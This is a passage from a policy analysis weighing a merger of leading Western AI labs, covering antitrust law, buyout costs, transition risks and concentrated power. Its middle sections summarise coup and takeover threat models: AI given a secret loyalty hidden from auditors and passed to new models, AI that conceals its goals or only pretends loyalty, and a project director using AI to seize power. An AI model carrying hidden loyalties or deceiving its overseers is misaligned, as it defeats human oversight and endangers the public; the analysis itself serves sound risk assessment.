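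Contracts need no new powers, but any lab that declined one could carry on training, so contracts alone cannot create a single project.

If the labs agreed to merge by themselves, they would face the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Merging the three leading labs would do that almost by definition. Federal agencies could decide not to sue, as the FTC did with the rocket merger, but state attorneys general and competitors could still go to court. The safe route is for Congress to exempt the merger.

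Passing a law to merge the labs would be slow. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A merger bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, including at least four Republicans, and then President Trump's signature. Much less ambitious AI bills are already stuck. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

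### Why safety talks raise antitrust questions

Competition law affects the labs even before they merge. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and the classic example is competitors agreeing to produce less. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would get fewer products and wait longer for them. Some legal experts think such an agreement could be an illegal "output restriction" whatever the motive, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

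Amodei therefore asked the government in September to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, through a standards body or waivers. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said he did not expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines already share sensitive safety information.

I think both can be right, because they seem to mean different things.

Lehane was talking about current discussions. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, describes them as cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down. Telling a rival how to detect a dangerous model is much like what airlines do, but agreeing with a rival not to train one for six months isn't.

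Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the two together could protect them from newcomers. In October the administration called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Officials who won't let the labs pause together are unlikely to let them merge on their own initiative, though they might accept a merger that the government controlled.

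Joel Thayer, a policy adviser writing in Townhall, argues that the White House accord removes any need for an exemption. That is true of audits, which each lab can arrange alone. But the accord sets no limit on pace, where Amodei most needs legal cover.

### The Banks-Schiff carve-out

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as stolen weights, help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay training or release if they first told the Justice Department the risk and the scope of the delay.

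To use the protection, a lab sued over such an agreement would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any purpose other than security was insubstantial. A pause that also let a trailing lab catch up could be hard to defend. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI security risks overall, and might argue this about a pause that would let China take the lead.

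The bill doesn't mention mergers, so it would help the comparison case rather than the single project. Separate labs could then delay jointly, which is one of the main benefits advocates expect from merging.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, a goal that wins support in Washington more easily than a slowdown would. Supporters tried to add the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June Representative Bob Latta offered a close equivalent, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would also require notice to the FTC. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year.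 But lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill in late November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An assessor should not count on the exemption until Congress passes a final text that contains it.

### Labs outside the United States

Congress cannot force the sale of Mistral, a French company, and France screens foreign takeovers of AI firms. Britain does too, and its consent could matter even in a merger of American companies, because Google DeepMind is based in London. British and EU competition authorities can also review mergers between foreign companies that sell in their markets.

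Each ally would therefore add at least one approval, and probably a condition, such as keeping a data centre or a research team at home. Barnett and Scher list three things that might persuade other countries to join: access to resources, access to AI capabilities and the threat of sanctions. Threatening allies with sanctions would conflict with relying on them to restrain Washington. Canada's main AI company, Cohere, would be awkward to recruit, since its chief executive already calls the labs' joint safety plans a cartel.

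### Paying the owners

Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November, shows how hard it is to estimate the cost of a buyout. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. Both valuations are *fully diluted*, meaning they include shares people have a right to obtain later. Without those shares, the closing value was about $1.27 trillion. The fully diluted valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price would add about $18 billion to the cost.

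OpenAI has no public share price because it has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion from private investors. Together the two companies would cost $3.15 trillion. For comparison, the federal government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025 and borrowed about $1.8 trillion of it.

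| Purchase of OpenAI and Anthropic | Price | Share of federal spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% of each | $0.31 trillion | 4% |
| Half of each | $1.58 trillion | 22% |
| All of both | $3.15 trillion | 45% |
| All of both, with a 30% premium | $4.10 trillion | 58% |

Google's AI lab would cost extra, and it has no price of its own because it is part of Alphabet.

The first row is based on the government's purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Trump told Time that he "might" do something similar with the AI labs. A similar stake in the labs would cost about 35 times as much. Like the Intel stake, it would come without a board seat, so the government still couldn't order a merger.

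The government could borrow the full $3.15 trillion. At 4% interest, that would cost $126 billion a year, and if the labs' profits covered the interest, taxpayers might lose little. But the market price reflects the profits investors expect from selling AI to the public, and a secret project that cut off the labs' customers would lose those profits after the government had paid for them.

Adding Anthropic's computing commitments to the purchase price would count them twice, because investors presumably allowed for them when they valued the shares. The project would still have to pay each bill as it came due.

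An exchange of shares would need no public money, but the owners would have to agree on what each lab is worth. Anthropic's owners would get 38% of the merged company if Google's lab were valued at $1.4 trillion, and 33% if it were valued at $2.1 trillion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Google among the buyers in Anthropic's private share sale in November, so Google would be on both sides of the negotiation.

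Talk of a takeover can move the share price, so a compulsory purchase law has to set a valuation date. When Britain nationalised its aircraft makers in 1977, it based payment on values from before March 1974. Some former owners, including Vickers, contested the amount until they lost at the European Court of Human Rights in 1986. By early December 2026, Anthropic had less than three weeks of share prices, which is a short record to base a trillion-dollar payment on.

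### Chips and weights

Chips can change owners faster than engineers can adapt software to run on them. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's. Code written for one kind often runs badly on another until engineers rework it. Chips in distant data centres are also hard to combine for one large training run, because the machines have to exchange data constantly. Many of the chips belong to cloud companies, whose leases may not allow a transfer, and others are being used to serve customers.

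Moving the weights would take them outside the defences built around them. Limits on outgoing data that would slow a thief would also slow the lab's own transfer. The lab could lift the limits for the move, which would remove that protection, or send encrypted drives by courier, which would involve more people.

The safest plan is probably to leave each lab's weights where they are and train the first joint model at a new site. The project would lose little by doing this, because engineers usually can't combine the weights of models with different designs.

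### Keeping the staff

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board then reinstated him. After a merger, researchers would have no other Western frontier lab to go to, but they could still retire, teach, start a company in another field or move abroad.

Many at Anthropic may soon be able to afford to leave. The National reports that shareholders who cannot yet sell will be able to do so in stages around the company's first earnings reports, which puts much of the selling in 2027. A merger that year would come just as staff became able to sell their shares.

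Government work would also add delay, because a top-secret clearance can take most of a year. Many leading researchers are foreign citizens, who usually can't get one. Barnett and Scher suggest offering companies inducements such as pay, more computing power, better data, help with security and less bureaucracy. A government project could offer most of these, but it would find it hard to reduce bureaucracy.

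### Google Brain and DeepMind

The closest precedent is Google's merger of its two AI labs. Google started Google Brain in California in 2011 and bought London-based DeepMind in 2014. The two worked separately for nine years. On 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google combined them as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became the company's chief scientist.

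Google Brain and DeepMind released their first big joint project, the Gemini model, on 6 December 2023, seven and a half months after Google announced their merger. In the meantime Google released PaLM 2, a model from its older line, so its products did not have to wait for the merger. Google was still reorganising in 2024, when it moved more model-building teams into the merged lab in April and the team behind the Gemini app in October.

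By 2026 the merged lab was one of the three leading Western labs. Google might not have managed that with two labs splitting its chips. But the merged lab was restructuring again, and Hassabis had handed over day-to-day control. Nobody can say how the two labs would have done apart, especially since the shock of ChatGPT would have brought them more money and attention anyway.

This was an easy merger. Both labs already had the same owner and used the same company's chips, so nobody had to buy out shareholders or get a competition authority's approval. No spy agency had years of warning that it was coming. Separate companies could therefore expect to take at least about seven and a half months to produce a joint model after the law passed.

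### Why the interval may be the most dangerous time

Security teams often catch thieves by looking for unusual behaviour, such as a large transfer at night or a new account with wide access. Both are normal during a changeover. Contractors arrive to move the systems, staff hold accounts at two organisations, and guards from one lab don't recognise employees of another. People with a grievance because the merger cancelled their projects may still have access to the weights.

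A hostile state that wanted to strike before the new defences were ready would also know when to act, because Congress would have debated the timetable in public.

Safety rules can also lapse in the gap. If Anthropic's evaluators have found a problem with a model and the new project has not yet appointed anyone with the power to stop it, the model may go ahead by default. Barnett and Scher ask how a national project could keep useful institutions such as safety teams and promises to stop at set thresholds. One simple answer is to keep every lab's old rules in force until the project replaces them, and to apply the strictest wherever they conflict.

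Racing could get worse before a merger reduced it. A lab that expects its share of the merged company to depend on its ranking has a strong reason to release an impressive model during the negotiations, and it could skip safety tests to have the model ready in time.

### The forced pooling in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, describes a much faster changeover. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing the leader and sell the leader most of their computing power. The leader's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%.

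Paying for the chips would be the easy part. At the end of 2025, China had roughly two million H100-equivalents, about 10% of the world's AI computing power, so an extra 30% of the world total would have been about six million. At an illustrative $30,000 each, they would cost $180 billion, less than 6% of the price of OpenAI and Anthropic. The same share would cost more by late 2027, when there will be more chips, but still far less than buying the two companies.

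The engineering is also plausible under the scenario's assumptions. The leader keeps its own staff, software and director and receives more chips, so it has no rival teams to reconcile. By then its AI systems program better than people, so adapting code to unfamiliar chips would be faster.

The legal basis is the weak point, since the Act gives no clear power to force a sale. An order might still work for a while. Truman held the steel mills for nearly two months before the Supreme Court ruled against him, and a frightened government might accept losing in court in exchange for two months of extra computing.

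By the formula used for pooled chips, 2.5 times the computing power is worth about four and a half months. The leader would lose that gain if the disruption delayed it by the same amount. The plan would also leave five companies with valuable weights, idle researchers and no reason to keep paying for expensive security, so their models might become easier to steal.

### Pricing only the finished project

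Advocates usually compare today's labs with the finished project and leave out the changeover. Suppose the chance of a serious theft or accident is 0.5% a month with separate labs under a realistic law, 1% a month during an 18-month changeover, and 0.25% a month in the finished project. Merging eventually halves the monthly risk, but the changeover first adds about nine percentage points. The finished project needs 36 months to offset them at a quarter of a point a month, so the merger breaks even four and a half years after the changeover begins. Hassabis expects AGI sooner than that, within two to three years.

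In general, if the changeover lasts $T$ months, raises monthly risk by $a$ during that time and lowers it by $b$ afterwards, the merger breaks even after about $T(1 + a/b)$ months. With the same risks, a six-month changeover would break even after 18 months, so shortening the changeover may matter more than perfecting the final design.

An advocate could fairly object that some months matter more than others. If the greatest danger comes when AI is about to surpass people, having the project finished by then might justify considerable risk beforehand. If each month of safety after the changeover counted four times as much, the 18-month changeover would break even after 27 months instead of 54. By the same reasoning, a late start is much worse, because the dangerous period could then arrive in the middle of the changeover.

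Governments and labs could shorten the changeover, which opponents mistakenly treat as fixed. They could draft the statute in advance, agree on a valuation date, get key staff security clearances early and rehearse the move with a model not worth stealing. They could also put all the labs on the same security standard before anyone merges, which would reduce the risk of theft even if the merger never happened.

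## Weigh concentrated power against reduced racing

Once the merger is complete, one organisation would build every frontier model in the West and have no domestic rival to race against. It would also be more powerful than any lab is today, and the people who control it could abuse that power or even use it to seize the government. An assessor has to estimate how much a merger would increase that danger and weigh it against how much it would reduce the danger from racing.

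### How merging concentrates power

If OpenAI built a model that could break into most government computers, Anthropic and Google would probably have similar models within months and could use them to find and repair the same weaknesses. After a merger, nobody else in the West could do this, and the merged project would also control the chips and staff now divided among several labs.

People outside the project would have less access to advanced AI. Competing labs try to sell better models sooner, to more customers and at lower prices, and Forethought expects a single project to do less of this because it would have no competitors. This would matter more the more capable AI became. If AI could prepare a court case in an hour and only the government's lawyers had it, for example, their opponents would be at a serious disadvantage.

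The project would also grow closer to the government. Forethought argues that governments have limited attention. A president might see each of four labs' chief executives a few times a year, but could see the director of a single project every week. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, the state would come to depend on the project, and each would find it harder to restrain the other.

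Merging the labs would make a secret loyalty harder to discover, because no rival engineers would be left to look for one, and outside auditors would have weaker AI and know less about the latest methods.

Forethought is unsure how large the overall effect would be. It could be massive or slight, depending on how well the project is designed and how concentrated power would become without a merger.

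### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey, and argue that AI that could do those jobs would remove this check. They are writing about systems far more capable than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at hacking, political strategy and designing weapons.

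Such systems might be openly loyal to one person. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the president insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots may carry out an illegal order.

The loyalty could also be secret. A lab's chief executive who had replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to hide a loyalty to him in the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the army would buy a model that had it. Researchers have already trained simple models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, though these are much cruder than the systems a coup would need.

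Someone with sole access to the best AI systems could hack into military robots or secretly build weapons, even if the army had no AI loyal to them. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

In one scenario from Forethought's report on coups, the US government merges all frontier AI under one authority in 2030 and gives its director broad powers. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. As the project nears superintelligence, he begins to fear what the Pentagon will do with it, so he has the AI build a hidden loyalty to him into every new system. Outside testers can't find it because their own AI is too far behind. The army installs the systems in its drones and tanks, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director surrounds the White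 House with robots.

That scenario requires an army that has handed much of its fighting to machines, which generals have good reasons to avoid. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that fear of a foreign rival could push them into it. In a second scenario, which doesn't require robots, a president centralises AI development, uses it to win landslide elections and prosecute his opponents, then carries out a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power to claim emergency powers. This seems more plausible in the near term, because the president would need only a large advantage in planning and persuasion.

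These are scenarios, and there is no record of AI-enabled coups from which to estimate their probability. Mature democracies have rarely had coups of any kind. But the three researchers attribute this to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting each other to do the same, and automation would weaken that safeguard.

### The safeguards they propose

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Auditors would check each model for hidden goals, using its training data and, ideally, its training code. Security would have to stop the lab's own executives from tampering with the models, since they have the most to gain. A test team would try to plant a secret loyalty to see whether anyone caught it.

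Other safeguards divide power among people. No single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. The public would have access to powerful AI for political strategy where possible. Otherwise, auditors, legislators from several parties and the developer's own staff would have the same access as the president and the executives.

A merger would make some of this easier, because auditors would have one developer to inspect and one set of rules to check. But it would rule out one of the strongest safeguards, building military AI with systems from several independent developers. The army could still buy drones from five manufacturers, but if all five used the project's AI to design them, one hidden loyalty could reach every drone. There would also be no equally capable outside models to monitor the project's models.

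The three researchers therefore advise governments to avoid centralising AI unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does centralise it, they want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and they prefer a partnership with companies to nationalisation.

### Four limits on a single project

A project limited to pre-training models could not charge monopoly prices, but it would still have the most capable model on its own servers before anyone else. Its director could use that model to plan or to hack without selling anything, and a hidden loyalty in the model might survive in every product that the companies built on it. The law could also restrain the director by requiring several people to approve any large use of the model inside the project and by letting outsiders read the records.

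If many firms resold the project's models, they would compete on price, which would solve much of the access problem. But the project would still choose which models they received and when, and labs already use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public. A fixed delay would leave resellers further behind as AI progress sped up. A limit on the gap in effective compute between the project's internal models and the resold ones, like the limit proposed for separate labs, would work better.

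Forethought also suggests restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These restrictions would stop it from buying influence as a rich company does. They would not stop a president from using the project's AI to plan his party's campaign, which he could do without lobbying anyone. Forethought's report on coups separately proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests, but this rule is hard to enforce. For example, an official who asks the AI which districts know least about a new tax credit may be doing her job or helping a campaign.

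Giving allies votes would put some of the control outside Washington. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield doubts that allies would get real votes even in the partnership he favours. He expects the US government to consult them and then decide alone. Their power would come from the threat to leave and withdraw their resources, such as Dutch, Japanese and South Korean contributions to the chip supply chain. He notes that East Asian allies depend on the United States for protection against China, which weakens their threat to leave.

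Leaving would also work too slowly to stop a coup. The project would keep the chips it already had, so losing its suppliers would hurt it over months or years, while a coup might take days. MacAskill's shutdown switches and divided weights could act fast enough if the technology worked. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mention the Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions between countries. That precedent is discouraging because Britain lost its right of consent a little over two years after the signing.

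### Rules compared with rivals

Forethought objects that the leaders of a single project could remove rival safety teams inside it more easily than they could remove competitors. The same objection applies to all four limits. A government could abolish an audit board with one line in a budget bill, but removing Google from AI development would take a new law, years of litigation and a great deal of money, and everyone would see it happening. Forethought's researchers have seen no convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring its checks once it has become very powerful.

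An advocate of merging can reply that rival labs also exist only as long as the law allows them. Congress would have to remove them to create the single project, and a frightened Congress could do that whether or not anyone had planned the merger well.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give some reasons to think rules could last. A government cannot change a contract's terms alone, and people who would lose influence if a safeguard disappeared have a reason to defend it. They also think many potential usurpers are opportunists who would seize power only if it were easy. This last reason is the most persuasive, because it means that a safeguard too weak to stop a determined plotter would still prevent some coups. It is also a reason to put the safeguards in place before the project has a director, while each party in Congress still has to worry that its opponents will appoint him.

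### When power concentrates without a merger

Advocates also argue that keeping the labs separate might not keep power divided, because rising costs or self-improving AI could leave one lab far ahead. Forethought's report on coups adds that the leading lab could then protect its position by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging them. That would leave a single project run by an unelected chief executive.

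Private power is hard to hold to account even before that happens. Belfield objects to a company making decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that it would share the benefits. Seven founders control most of the votes at Anthropic, and the public cannot vote them out. Hadshar and Davidson concede that fierce competition could make a secret loyalty easier to insert, because a chief executive could use the race as an excuse to skip the checks that would catch it.

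More labs also mean more people in a position to attempt a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab's leader has a 2% chance of trying to seize power with AI, and that an attempt would succeed half the time if no comparable lab existed to expose or resist it. The risk from the leader of a single project is then 1%. With three labs, the combined risk is about 0.6% if rivals cut the chance of success to 10%, but about 1.2% if they cut it only to 20%. Three labs therefore have a lower risk of a successful coup by a lab's leader than one only if rivalry cuts a plotter's chance of success by more than two thirds.

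This calculation leaves out the government. A merger would not reduce the number of politicians who might attempt a coup, because the country has one president however many labs it has. It would also give those politicians one organisation to capture instead of three, which probably outweighs the benefit of having fewer chief executives.

Belfield ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. Private projects come last on legitimacy, security and safety, but a purely national project comes last on resistance to misuse, peacefulness and avoiding a race with other states. His case for an allied project therefore does not support a merger that only Washington controls.

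A merger could make power less concentrated in the unusual case where separate American labs would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, and the merger slowed them enough for China to keep up. Hadshar and Davidson mention this possibility but give it little weight.

### What Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent test of whether several suppliers can restrain a government. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, two of the tools a coup leader would most want. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

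The dispute ended a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a *supply chain risk* under two laws, a label that shuts a company out of military contracts. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that President Trump also banned the company's products across the government, and that Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it.

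Courts have disagreed about the designations of Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety and blocked the wider bans. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary, attributes the difference to the wording of the two laws. The law before Lin concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems, while the law before the appeals court covers anyone able to deny or disrupt a system's operation, whatever their intentions. Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to review the decision.

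Competition helped Anthropic refuse. It had other customers and could sue. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but investors valued it at well over a trillion dollars in November. The director of a single project that depended on the government might have lost his job before the public heard about the disagreement.

But competition did not make the refusal effective, because the Pentagon needed only one other lab to accept its terms. Having several labs makes an improper demand much more likely to be exposed than blocked. If each of three labs independently had a 50% chance of refusing such a demand, the chance that all three refused would be only 12.5%, while the chance that at least one refused, and could tell the public why, would be 87.5%.

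The September ruling also weakens a safeguard that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought especially promising: using the terms of government contracts to limit what officials may do. They were right that a government cannot rewrite those terms by itself, but the Pentagon punished the supplier for keeping them, and an appeals court allowed it. Other labs will probably consider this when they negotiate their own contracts.

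Supporters of the Pentagon can fairly say that elected governments should decide how an army fights, and that a company that vetoes military decisions exercises unaccountable private power. That argument would be stronger if Congress had passed a law on autonomous weapons and Anthropic were resisting it. The Pentagon instead demanded freedom to do whatever existing law did not forbid, and that law was not written with this technology in mind.

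### Is AI takeover more than twice as bad as a coup?

Suppose, using invented numbers, merging the labs would cut the chance of AI takeover from 8% to 7%, because the project would rush less, but raise the chance of an AI-enabled coup from 2% to 4%. The merger would remove one percentage point of takeover risk and add two points of coup risk, so it would be worthwhile only if a takeover would be more than twice as bad as a coup.

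If a merger lowers takeover risk by $a$ points and raises coup risk by $b$ points, it reduces expected harm when a takeover is more than $b/a$ times as bad as a coup. The table shows how much this threshold depends on the estimates.

| Takeover risk | Coup risk | Merging pays if a takeover is |
|---|---|---|
| 8% to 7% | 2% to 4% | More than 2 times as bad as a coup |
| 8% to 4% | 2% to 4% | More than half as bad |
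| 8% to 7% | 2% to 2.5% | More than half as bad |
| 8% to 7% | 2% to 10% | More than 8 times as bad |
| 40% to 35% | 2% to 4% | More than 0.4 times as bad |
| 8% to 8.5% | 2% to 4% | Never |

The outcome in the last row is a real possibility. If a merger made China speed up and the project rushed to stay ahead, takeover risk could rise, and the merger would increase both dangers.

People disagree about how much worse an AI takeover would be than a coup. A takeover could kill everyone, while a dictator would presumably want some people alive. But earlier dictatorships ended when the ruler died or his supporters deserted him, and AI could change that. Forethought's report on coups warns that a coup leader could replace even his closest allies with machines, use AI to preserve his goals far into the future, and perhaps extend his rule over the rest of the world. If a takeover counts as a loss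 of 100, the merger in the first row is worthwhile when a coup counts as a loss of 40, but not when it counts as a loss of 60.

The two dangers also overlap. Someone might stage a coup with AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and the AI could later seize power from them. If a quarter of coups ended that way, the two extra points of coup risk would include half a point of extra takeover risk. Unless the original estimate of 7% already allowed for this, the merger would reduce takeover risk by only half a point and add one and a half points of risk of lasting human dictatorship. The merger would then be worthwhile only if an AI takeover were more than three times as bad as a lasting human dictatorship.

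The process of combining the labs would have a similar effect. If it added half a point of takeover risk, it would halve the benefit in the first row, and a takeover would have to be more than four times as bad as a coup for the merger to be worthwhile.

People often add up the percentages, which assumes that a coup and a takeover are equally bad. In the first row, the total risk rises from 10% to 11%, so an opponent could say that the merger makes the world less safe. Some advocates make the opposite mistake and treat takeover as so terrible that coups don't matter, which would justify any amount of concentrated power for the smallest reduction in takeover risk. Both sides should state how many times worse they think a takeover would be before they see the other estimates, so that they aren't tempted to choose a number that fits their conclusion.

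### "Probably net bad"

In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because of the risks from concentrated power. They expect the benefits to be small, given what regulation could do for separate labs and how China might respond. They call this conclusion a best guess and say that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. Both also worked on the report on coups, so the two publications should not count as independent support for each other.

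They list several ways they could be wrong, besides their doubts about security, regulation and China. Someone might design a single project that reliably shared its AI and prevented coups, although they have seen no very convincing design. The risk of AI takeover, or of the spread of technology that could end the world, might also be high enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They doubt this but have not modelled it. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that many other people's estimates are higher.

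The conclusion depends heavily on that estimate. If a critic puts takeover risk at 40% and expects a merger to cut it by the same one-eighth, the risk falls by five percentage points instead of one, as the fifth row of the table shows. She could then support the merger even if she thought a coup was twice as bad as a takeover. She could agree fully with Forethought about how a merger would concentrate power and still reach the opposite conclusion.

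Hadshar and Davidson also think that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. The table shows how this could be true. A well-designed project that raised coup risk only to 2.5% would be worthwhile if a takeover were more than half as bad as a coup, while a careless one that raised it to 10% would be worthwhile only if a takeover were more than eight times as bad.

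MacAskill's preference for an international project depends on whether the founding countries' votes and the physical controls would remain effective. Barnett and Scher expect the danger of losing control of AI to stay high under an American national project. If they are right, such a merger would raise the risk of a coup for almost no benefit.
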